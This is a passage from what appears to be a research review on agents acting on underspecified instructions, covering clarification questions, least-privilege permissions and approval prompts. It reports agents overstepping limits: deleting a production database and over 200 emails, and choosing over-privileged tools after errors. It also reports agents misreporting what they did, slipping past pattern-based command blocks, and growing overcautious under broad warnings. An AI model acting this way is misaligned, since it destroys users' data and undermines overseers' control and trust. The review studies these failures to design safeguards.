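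Their follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. In 10,000 tests, agents in OpenHands overstepped most, in 36.2% of runs on average, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% in the other three harnesses. The two studies measure different things. *SNARE* favors scenarios that have already led an agent to overstep, and it counts any added or deleted file as an overstep, even one the user would have accepted. Both studies found large differences between harnesses, but together they don't establish which harness is safest.

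### Rewriting a vague instruction

The experiments support a simple rule for users: name the object and state the limit. "Tidy up this folder" does neither. A safer version would be:

> Delete scratch.tmp and .DS_Store from this folder. Leave all other files and subfolders as they are. If anything else looks like clutter, list it and I'll decide.

Many everyday verbs, such as "tidy", don't specify an action as clearly as "delete" does. In test cases from *AgentAbstain* (2026), "finalize" could mean saving or sending, and "clear" could mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving. OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that a request like "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data.

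The two file names specify which files the agent should act on. Someone who doesn't know the names can first ask the agent to list the files and then choose from the list. Similarly, in an office task, the user can identify Alice's email by its date as well as its subject.

The second sentence sets the limit. It rules out everything except the two named files, so it protects .env.old even if the user has forgotten that the file exists. "Don't delete any passwords" would protect the file only if the agent realized that it contained passwords. The last sentence gives the agent something harmless to do if it thinks anything else is clutter.

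Stating what one believes about the object can also help. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and sometimes added "It is empty." When the record showed that the folder held a file, adding the sentence reduced the rate at which 27 earlier models went ahead from 67% to 28% across this and similar tasks. When the claim was true, the models went ahead more often than they did without it, so the extra caution did not make them less useful. The agents seem to have treated the sentence as a claim to check.

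A claim about other objects had the opposite effect. Adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" made earlier models more likely to act when the search returned two. Across similar tasks, the rate at which they acted rose from 65% to 78%. Describing the object the agent will change is therefore safer than assuring the agent that no others exist.

### What better wording cannot fix

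People often don't know what a task involves until they see the result. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 coding sessions and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so the retry charges customers twice. The owner could not have warned the agent without knowing what was in the logs. PocketOS is a similar case, since few people assigning a routine task in staging would think to rule out deleting a production database.

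Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the opening instruction covers at most two of five requirements and the agent can discover the rest from the project. The success rates of eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with complete ones. The researchers conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and investigate the rest.

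That advice conflicts with the advice to set strict limits. An agent that looks for unstated needs may assume permission that nobody gave, while one that follows the request literally will charge customers twice. Letting the agent read widely but change little resolves part of the conflict, since checking the payment logs harms nobody. But fixing the double charge goes beyond a request to "add a retry module", so the agent has to either use some judgment or ask the user.

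General warnings can also make agents hesitate when nothing is wrong. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the standing instructions that limited agents to what the user's words authorized. When a search reported a second match but showed only one, the line cut the rate at which earlier models acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one match and nothing was wrong. When the search gave no sign of the second match, the line made agents more hesitant without making them any better at telling the two situations apart.

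A clear limit also works only if the agent obeys it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave eight models security tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written limit, and the models kept to the limit in 34.4% to 86.7% of cases. The goal and the limit seldom conflict so directly in everyday tasks, but agents in Tang and colleagues' session logs often ignored clear instructions too. A file that exists in only one copy therefore still needs a backup or a permission that prevents its deletion.

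## Getting agents to ask for clarification

An agent can fill a gap in an instruction by asking the user a question before it acts. It has to notice that something is missing, choose a question the user can answer, and use the answer. It can fail at any of these steps. An agent tidying the folder may treat .env.old as clutter without asking. It may ask whether the deployment configuration still references the file, which many users couldn't answer. Or it may ask a good question, be told that the user needs the file, and delete it anyway because the harness dropped the answer from a long session.

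### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every detail would be of little use, so it needs a way to decide which questions to ask. Decision theory offers a measure called the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before choosing. A question is worth asking when that improvement outweighs the disruption to the user. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was an email assistant that estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected benefit.

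Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old customer list, and the folder holds two lists, from 2023 and 2024. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means the 2023 list. Rebuilding the wrong list would take the user four hours, while answering a question would take two minutes, including the time needed to get back to other work. If the agent guesses, the expected loss is 20% of 240 minutes, or 48 minutes. If it asks, the cost is two minutes. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of the question. Asking is better than guessing when

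p × L > c

In this case the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.8%. But if the agent can move the list to the recycle bin, and restoring it takes five minutes, the expected loss from guessing falls to one minute and asking is no longer worthwhile. A similar calculation applies to confirmation prompts.

The agent could also leave both lists alone. If an unwanted list wastes only ten minutes of the user's time, doing nothing is better than guessing, and asking saves eight minutes instead of 46.

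The result depends heavily on the agent's estimate of p. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of a mistake at 0.05% will not ask about the customer lists, even when the user would lose four hours if it deleted the wrong one. Agents also seem to give L too little weight, since those that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as readily when an instruction mentioned a production system as when it did not.

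The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a threshold. A single threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do, so unless someone adjusted it for each action, the agent would be as likely to ask about a choice of font as about an equally unclear deletion.

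### How agents do at each step

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the three steps on 500 software issues, reports of bugs or missing features in real Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o summarized every issue, keeping the general problem clear but removing the details needed to solve it, such as error messages and code. Agents then worked with the full issue, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the original issue, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change. It was told to say "I don't have that information" when a question went beyond these.

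Every model solved more issues when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary, with relative gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of issues when it could ask questions, which suggests that it solved about half with the full issue.

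These results are weak evidence of whether agents notice gaps, because the prompt stated that details were missing and required agents to ask. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and let them decide whether to ask. The prompts ranged from a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear to one stressing that success depended on asking.

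| Model | Gaps missed, neutral prompt | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Gaps missed, strongest prompt | Needless questions, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

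The stronger prompt changed how often most models asked but didn't make them much better at telling the two kinds of issue apart. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking almost every time, and Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. However, the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the summaries left out more technical detail than vague issues written by real users usually do.

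The models also differed in what they asked. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per issue, limited to what it couldn't find out for itself. Qwen, when forced to ask, used six questions to get about the same amount of information. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the simulated user didn't know, and Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen also had trouble using the answers. After the user told it which file to change, it sometimes searched the code for the same file again.

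### A separate agent for noticing doubt

An agent working on a task may have trouble noticing that the task is unclear. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore divided the work between two agents. One reads the record so far and looks for missing information, while the other explores and edits the code. On the same 500 issues with details removed, this pair, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

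A developer's blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from the study. The agent solved 54.8% of issues when it could not ask questions and 70.4% when given full detail, so the pair's 69.4% recovered nearly all of the loss. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of issues, about three each time. It solved 76.9% of the remaining issues, almost the same share as the agent that could not ask, so it seems to have skipped questions mostly where they would have added little. A pair using another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% of issues but asked questions on 87% of them, nearly nine each time.

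The pair also asked earlier, with 42% of its questions coming early in the task and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had already committed to an approach. This timing matters more for faulty delegation than for bug fixing, because an agent may already have deleted something by the time it asks whether it should.

Dividing the work doesn't ensure that agents notice when they need to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) compares several methods on another coding benchmark, using agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that the approach from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions. The paper proposes a method that generates many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. With the same limit of five questions, this method balanced missed and needless questions better for all four agents tested.

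### Questions that people can answer

An agent can recognize that information is missing without knowing what to ask for. In Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models working on logic problems struggled to identify the facts they needed even when told how many were missing. And if an agent does ask the right question, a real user may not know the answer.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions that are both useful and answerable. To estimate usefulness, they removed different kinds of information from software issues and measured how strongly each was associated with success. Error details, such as crash messages, had the strongest association, although the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking. They counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the shortened version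 didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things the person could see or copy, such as the software version, while unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run.

The training rewarded questions for asking about important information and for being answerable, and penalized those that repeated the issue or could have applied to any issue. Different models then wrote questions for 250 issues, a simulated user answered the questions, and the same coding agent attempted every fix.

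| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and succeeded on only three more issues out of 250, so its main benefit is saving the user time. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while the trained model asked none.

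When the researchers left out the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. The figures support this only weakly, because GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as rarely (34%) and still raised success to 29.6%. Even the fully trained model's questions were answerable only 37% of the time.

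In the folder example, an agent following this advice might ask, "One file contains passwords for a live service. Do you have them saved anywhere else?" The user could answer without knowing what a .env file is, although the agent would have to look inside the file before asking, which is risky if it can send data elsewhere.

### Asking too little and too much

Both errors do more harm in long tasks, because a wrong assumption can affect many later steps and each question may hold up the work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the information mattered. The agents always failed some of the 285 altered tasks, sometimes succeeded at others, and reliably worked out what was missing in the rest. The researchers then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user.

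On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs, averaging 1.7 per run when it asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73%, averaging 1.1. Both solved 32 percentage points more tasks than they did without the tool, so GPT-5.2's extra questions did not lead to a larger gain. A model acting as judge rated GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31% of the runs in which it did. Asking more did help on the coding tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

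Agents ask fewer questions when interruptions seem less welcome. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The questions raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive. It therefore got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half of the questions, as one would expect if it dropped the less valuable ones first. A user can get some of this effect by adding a sentence to the instruction that says when interruptions are welcome.

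Agents are less likely to notice a vague detail than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it could prompt a question. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, found a similar pattern when they made 750 programming problems ambiguous in three ways. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clear versions but only 9% of the ambiguous ones, and it did worst (7%) when a vague term replaced a precise one. The drop is this large partly because a programming problem has one correct behavior, which a guess rarely matches. But "tidy" and "clean up" are also vague terms, so requests that use them may be among the least likely to prompt a question.

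Li and colleagues also measured how many exchanges an agent needed to get each missing detail. GPT-5-Coder asked its questions together in one message and recovered 95% of the missing technical details, in 1.5 exchanges on average. Qwen2.5-Coder asked one question at a time, identifying what else it needed only after each reply, and recovered 64% in an average of 2.4 exchanges.

### Whether questions defeat the purpose of delegating

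People delegate a task so that they can stop paying attention to it, but they have to return to it whenever the agent asks a question. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. The delay can be the most serious. If an agent starts work in the evening and needs an answer ten minutes later, its user may not see the question until the next morning, with the work still undone. Asking questions doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's work either. In *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

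An agent can reduce these drawbacks by asking all its questions before work starts, while the user is still there. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes a system for building operating systems in which one agent questions the developer about requirements and design choices. After each answer, it examines the code again, since the answer may expose another gap. Another agent starts writing code only once the developer and the first agent agree on what the program should do and where the task ends.

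Zitnik Lab found that models usually did better when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked the same number in one message, because each answer could inform the next question. The most common flaw Pu and colleagues found was questions that combined several requests. Some gaps also appear only during the work, as the many questions asked midway in *Ask or Assume?* suggest. A sensible compromise is for the agent to read the relevant files first, without changing anything, and then ask a few short questions together. The Decoder reported on a test in which search agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed without asking and 52% for those that searched repeatedly and still guessed. The agents chose their own approach, so some of the difference may come from which models and tasks ended up in each group.

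Another way is to state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes this from asking and from failing to notice the gap. The agent might write, "I took 'old' to mean the 2023 list and moved it to the recycle bin." The user loses no time if the assumption is right and can correct it if it is wrong. This is reasonable for a draft or a file that is easy to restore, because L is small. It is a poor choice for sending an email or permanently deleting a database, because the user would learn of the assumption too late. This approach also depends on the user reading the message while the mistake is still easy to fix, and on the agent reporting its actions accurately, which the coding agents in Tang and colleagues' logs often failed to do.

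### What simulated users and benchmarks leave out

The gains in these studies were measured with simulated users, who answer at once and are rarely wrong. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. That user also knew which files to change, which someone reporting a bug often doesn't. A real user may be away, misread the question, or approve whatever the agent seems to prefer. In the customer list example, if the user picks the wrong list 5% of the time, an expected loss of 12 minutes remains after asking, so the question saves 34 minutes instead of 46. It is still worth asking, but a question that barely saved time with a perfect user would not be.

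Tasks are harder when the simulated user is less cooperative. Scale Labs built a simulated developer who starts with a vague request, reveals requirements gradually and adds new constraints after looking at the agent's work. The best models solved about half of the coding tasks when they received all the requirements in one instruction, but only a quarter when they worked with this user. The lower figure reflects the difficulty of revising earlier work as well as asking for clarification.

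Benchmarks also don't measure how often agents stop to ask in everyday use, since their designers remove information on purpose. Even with an ask tool available, agents in *LHAW* asked in anywhere from 0% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses and found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. A model that asks readily in one product may therefore not do so in another.

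Most of these studies measure whether the agent finished the task, but faulty delegation often involves an agent that finishes the task and damages something else. *AM-Bench* measures the two separately. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks and made either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but they cut the share of runs that stayed within the intended limits by 73 points. Some of that fall is unavoidable because the scoring included limits the agent had no way of knowing, but users often leave limits unstated too.

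The researchers then estimated how much answers would help by assuming that every agent that asked a question would go on to do as well as the same agent with complete instructions. On this generous assumption, much of the unfinished work would be completed, but most of the constraint violations would remain. Those violations must come mainly from runs in which the agent never asked. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but one that doesn't know a file is off limits can finish the job without seeing any sign of a problem.

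## Limiting what an agent can reach

Limits on access work whether or not an agent has understood its task, so they can stop mistakes that a clear instruction or a question would not prevent. An agent that doesn't know a file is off limits still can't delete it without permission. The rule for setting these limits is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the rule in 1975 and wrote that its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors.

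Much recent work on agents applies the rule to other threats. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Noyan is concerned with compromised and misaligned agents, but the argument applies equally to an agent that has misread a request.

Most agents start with far more access than they need. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents receive every tool of every connected service at the start of a session, so the software doesn't have to determine which tools the task requires. Granting excess access predates agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

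### What a permission can limit

A permission can limit which objects an agent can reach and which operations it can perform on them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools and access to that repository alone. If the user connects it with an older type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A newer type of token can restrict it to reading one repository. A limit on operations would also have prevented PocketOS's web-domain token from being used to delete the company's database.

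A permission can also expire. Microsoft advises companies to give an agent minimal access by default, raise it only while a particular job requires more, and lower it automatically afterwards. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

Finally, a permission can cap an amount, such as the size of a payment or the number of records an agent may change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the amount, the recipient and the file path among the details a rule can check on each call. Caps are useful when nobody can say in advance which objects the agent should act on. The OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails, but a cap that required it to ask before deleting more than ten would have limited the loss to ten.

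### Where limits take effect

The service an agent connects to enforces the limits of the agent's credential. If a token permits only reading, the service rejects a request to delete, whichever program sends it.

A tool list limits what an agent can do before the agent tries to act. If the harness leaves the delete tool out of the list it gives the model, the model can't call it. This limit is weak if the list still includes a general-purpose tool, such as one that runs any command, because the agent may be able to use that tool to delete things instead.

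A sandbox limits what commands can do on the computer where they run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files and restricted network access. A file rule protects only particular files or folders. Either the harness or the filesystem can apply it, and Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that does.

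These limits differ in strength because some apply to a command's effect and others only to its wording. A harness that checks wording compares each command with a list of patterns and might, for example, block the usual command for deleting files. But a script or another program can delete the same files without matching the pattern. An agent may get around the rule without intending to, because when one command fails it may try another that has the same effect.

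Rules that allow commands have a similar weakness. A rule that permits every command starting with "python" permits anything a Python program can do, including deleting files.

An operating system can instead block the change itself, however the agent words the command. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) used such limits to test coding agents. Every program an agent started inherited the limits, so the agent could not avoid them by starting another program.

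### How MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

Choosing a narrow scope by hand takes knowledge that most users lack. Google Calendar alone has 17 kinds of permission covering 37 operations. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe a program that chooses the scope automatically. MiniScope sits between the agent and online services such as Gmail. It withholds the user's real credentials from the agent, which starts with no permissions.

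Many online services use a standard called OAuth to give other software access to a user's account without sharing the password. The user grants one or more scopes, each of which unlocks a fixed set of operations. MiniScope reads these sets from the service's public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing scope A below scope B if B unlocks everything A does and more.

The researchers treat a scope that unlocks more operations as more sensitive. This is simple to compute, but it ignores how many objects each operation can reach. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading only public events ranks as more sensitive than one for reading events in general, because it unlocks more operations.

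When the user makes a request, the agent draws up a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits all of them, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it unlocks. Let x be 1 for a scope that MiniScope selects and 0 for one that it doesn't. The task is to minimize

sum over all scopes of (cost × x)

while making sure that, for every planned call, at least one selected scope permits it.

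Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than a task needs, because several scopes may permit the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are permitted by several scopes. Suppose scope X unlocks five operations and scope Y unlocks six. A task needs two calls, and either scope permits the first but only Y permits the second. Choosing call by call would select both scopes, whose counts add up to 11, although Y alone covers both calls with a count of six. MiniScope finds the set with the lowest total using integer linear programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices. It keeps the scopes the user has already granted and adds only those that are missing.

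If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user for permission, with options like those in a phone's permission prompts: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. It then checks each call against the granted scopes before attaching the user's credentials and passing the call on. If an agent with permission to read email later tries to delete a message, MiniScope has to ask the user again.

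MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, not from the user's instruction. If an agent misreads a request and plans to delete emails, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that lets it delete emails. The user can still refuse, but whether they do depends on how carefully they read the permission prompt.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. MiniScope made tasks take 1% to 6% longer, not counting the time users would spend answering prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user's habits.

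The researchers also had language models choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. When the first three erred, they usually granted too much. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's on average, and Gemini's allowed 49% more. These tasks also took about 20 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes, compared with five for MiniScope. The comparison favors MiniScope because the researchers judged every choice by MiniScope's own measure. It still suggests that ordinary software is the better tool once someone has defined what "smallest" means.

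Zhu and colleagues then applied the same calculation to commercial products and found six connections that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only to read email but also requested permission to change and delete it. Its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

A company might prefer to give an agent both modest and powerful tools and rely on it to use the modest ones. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three modest tools make the change through the normal personnel process, and three powerful ones bypass that process, for instance by writing directly to the employee database. Any of the six can do the job, but the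 first call to each modest tool returns a temporary error.

Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models mostly did this in response to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, compared with 13 in which it did so after one modest tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. The PocketOS agent likewise turned to a powerful token after a problem with its credentials.

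Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably teach it to avoid needlessly powerful tools, which is evidently a separate skill. The training cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of choosing such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and labeled each tool with its level of power. The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Agents tried each weaker tool once and then used a powerful one, although retrying a weaker tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from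 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools under any condition, but it often gave up after three errors. It finished only 19.9% of scenarios when given neither the labels nor the instruction.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without showing them how powerful each tool was. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarizes the result as substantial over-privilege, which increased when requests were incomplete. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked it. Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth having, but an agent can't choose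 a powerful tool that the harness leaves off its list.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Narrow permissions mean more requests for access, and people tire of answering them. One way to reduce the requests is to predict the answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide, for a series of tasks, whether it could share particular data, such as a passport number, with a particular tool. A language model then used some of each person's decisions, along with their background details and the choices of similar people, to predict their other decisions.

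The system's predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. It granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, and denied it in 14.8% of the cases where the person had agreed. Participants agreed in about 69% of the test cases, so always granting access would have been right 69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident, but it then answered about a quarter of requests and left the rest to the user. With no earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%.

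Even a perfect prediction would reproduce the user's mistakes. The study included some data that the tasks didn't require, and 90% of participants overshared on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed the data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The study covered only data sharing in imagined situations, so it offers little evidence about predicting whether someone would let an agent delete a file.

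Another approach is to predict what the task needs instead of what the user would say. Noyan trained a small model to read descriptions of office tasks and choose from 15 permissions. On 100 test tasks, it withheld a necessary permission from 21% and granted an unnecessary one to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld necessary permissions less often (11%) but granted unnecessary ones more often (42%). *Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the wording of the task and asks the user about any call that the wording doesn't cover. If the instruction is underspecified, the user therefore still has to answer a question, which is probably the right outcome but doesn't save them any effort.

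### What tight limits cost

To measure how much limits keep agents from doing useful work, Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy modeled on those of large organizations. The policy allowed connections only to a fixed list of websites, made most system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

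Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Among the rest, success fell mainly on tasks whose usual solution no longer worked. On 32 of these, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, as agents spent time on workarounds and often ran out. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked, success barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). A limit therefore has little effect on success if it blocks only what the task doesn't need. The agents learned of the limits only when an action failed, so telling them in advance might make the drop smaller. The study did not measure how much damage the limits would have prevented.

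Limiting an agent's access is difficult because it requires knowing in advance what a task will need. In the GitHub example, read-only access is ideal for summarizing issues, but the user's next task, fixing a program that no longer builds, requires changing code. The one after that may involve another repository. A user who has to adjust the token each time will be tempted to create one that covers everything.

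Microsoft describes two ways that agents in companies end up with more access than they need. A team gives an agent permission to read, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the fixes require. Or the team grants full administrator rights to get a trial working and never narrows them.

Anthropic's figures suggest that individual users do much the same. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like the "python" one above, which permit almost anything. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had made it almost unlimited; in the second, about half had, or roughly a quarter of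 all active users. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing prompts with an automated check, but they are also relevant to designing limits. A sandbox confines a command when it runs, whereas a rule that approves commands in advance only removes the prompt. People who are going to stop reading prompts are therefore safer if they set up a sandbox first.

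Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose making limits easier to loosen temporarily. The agent would start with little access and could borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowed access would expire automatically, and more powerful access would use up a budget faster. If the agent kept needing the same extra access, the owner could make it permanent. This would address the habit of widening permissions and forgetting about them, but the researchers have not yet tested it in practice.

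### Damage within the limits

An agent can still ruin whatever it has permission to change. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent a wrong call within a scope the user has granted. Permission to send Slack messages, for instance, typically lets an agent message anyone in the workspace, including the wrong person. A finer rule could name the recipient, but the researchers chose broader permissions because they expected that users asked about every recipient would approve the requests without reading them.

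Even a very precise rule checks only whether the agent may take an action, not whether the action is a good idea. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a system that checks every call may still permit calls based on outdated information. Similarly, an agent needs the same permission to forward the wrong one of Alice's two "Q3 Plan" emails as to forward the right one.

Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do when it is given faulty instructions. If it can change only one document, a mistake can damage only that document. But that may be the document the user cares about most, since it is the one they asked the agent to work on. An agent needs permission to edit a syllabus to renumber its pages, and that permission also lets it erase the text.

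## What people catch when asked to approve actions

An agent with permission to edit a syllabus can erase it as well as renumber it. A person asked to approve the edit can usually tell which the agent is about to do, so a confirmation prompt can stop mistakes that the agent's permissions allow. How well this works depends on how often people notice the one bad action among many good ones.

### Too many prompts and too much trust

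Approval fatigue and automation bias both lead people to approve actions they should reject. Approval fatigue comes from the number of prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it adequately, comes from trust in the system, so it can affect how people respond to even the first prompt.

The remedies differ too. Showing fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but a user who assumes the agent knows what it is doing could still approve a prompt unread, even if it were the only one that week.

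*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which people stop monitoring an automated system closely. It finds that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This is the normal situation for someone who has delegated a task to an agent.

Zhong and colleagues write that users who switch off approvals do so because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Reading 200 prompts at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour, which makes fatigue easy to understand.

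### How people responded to earlier warnings

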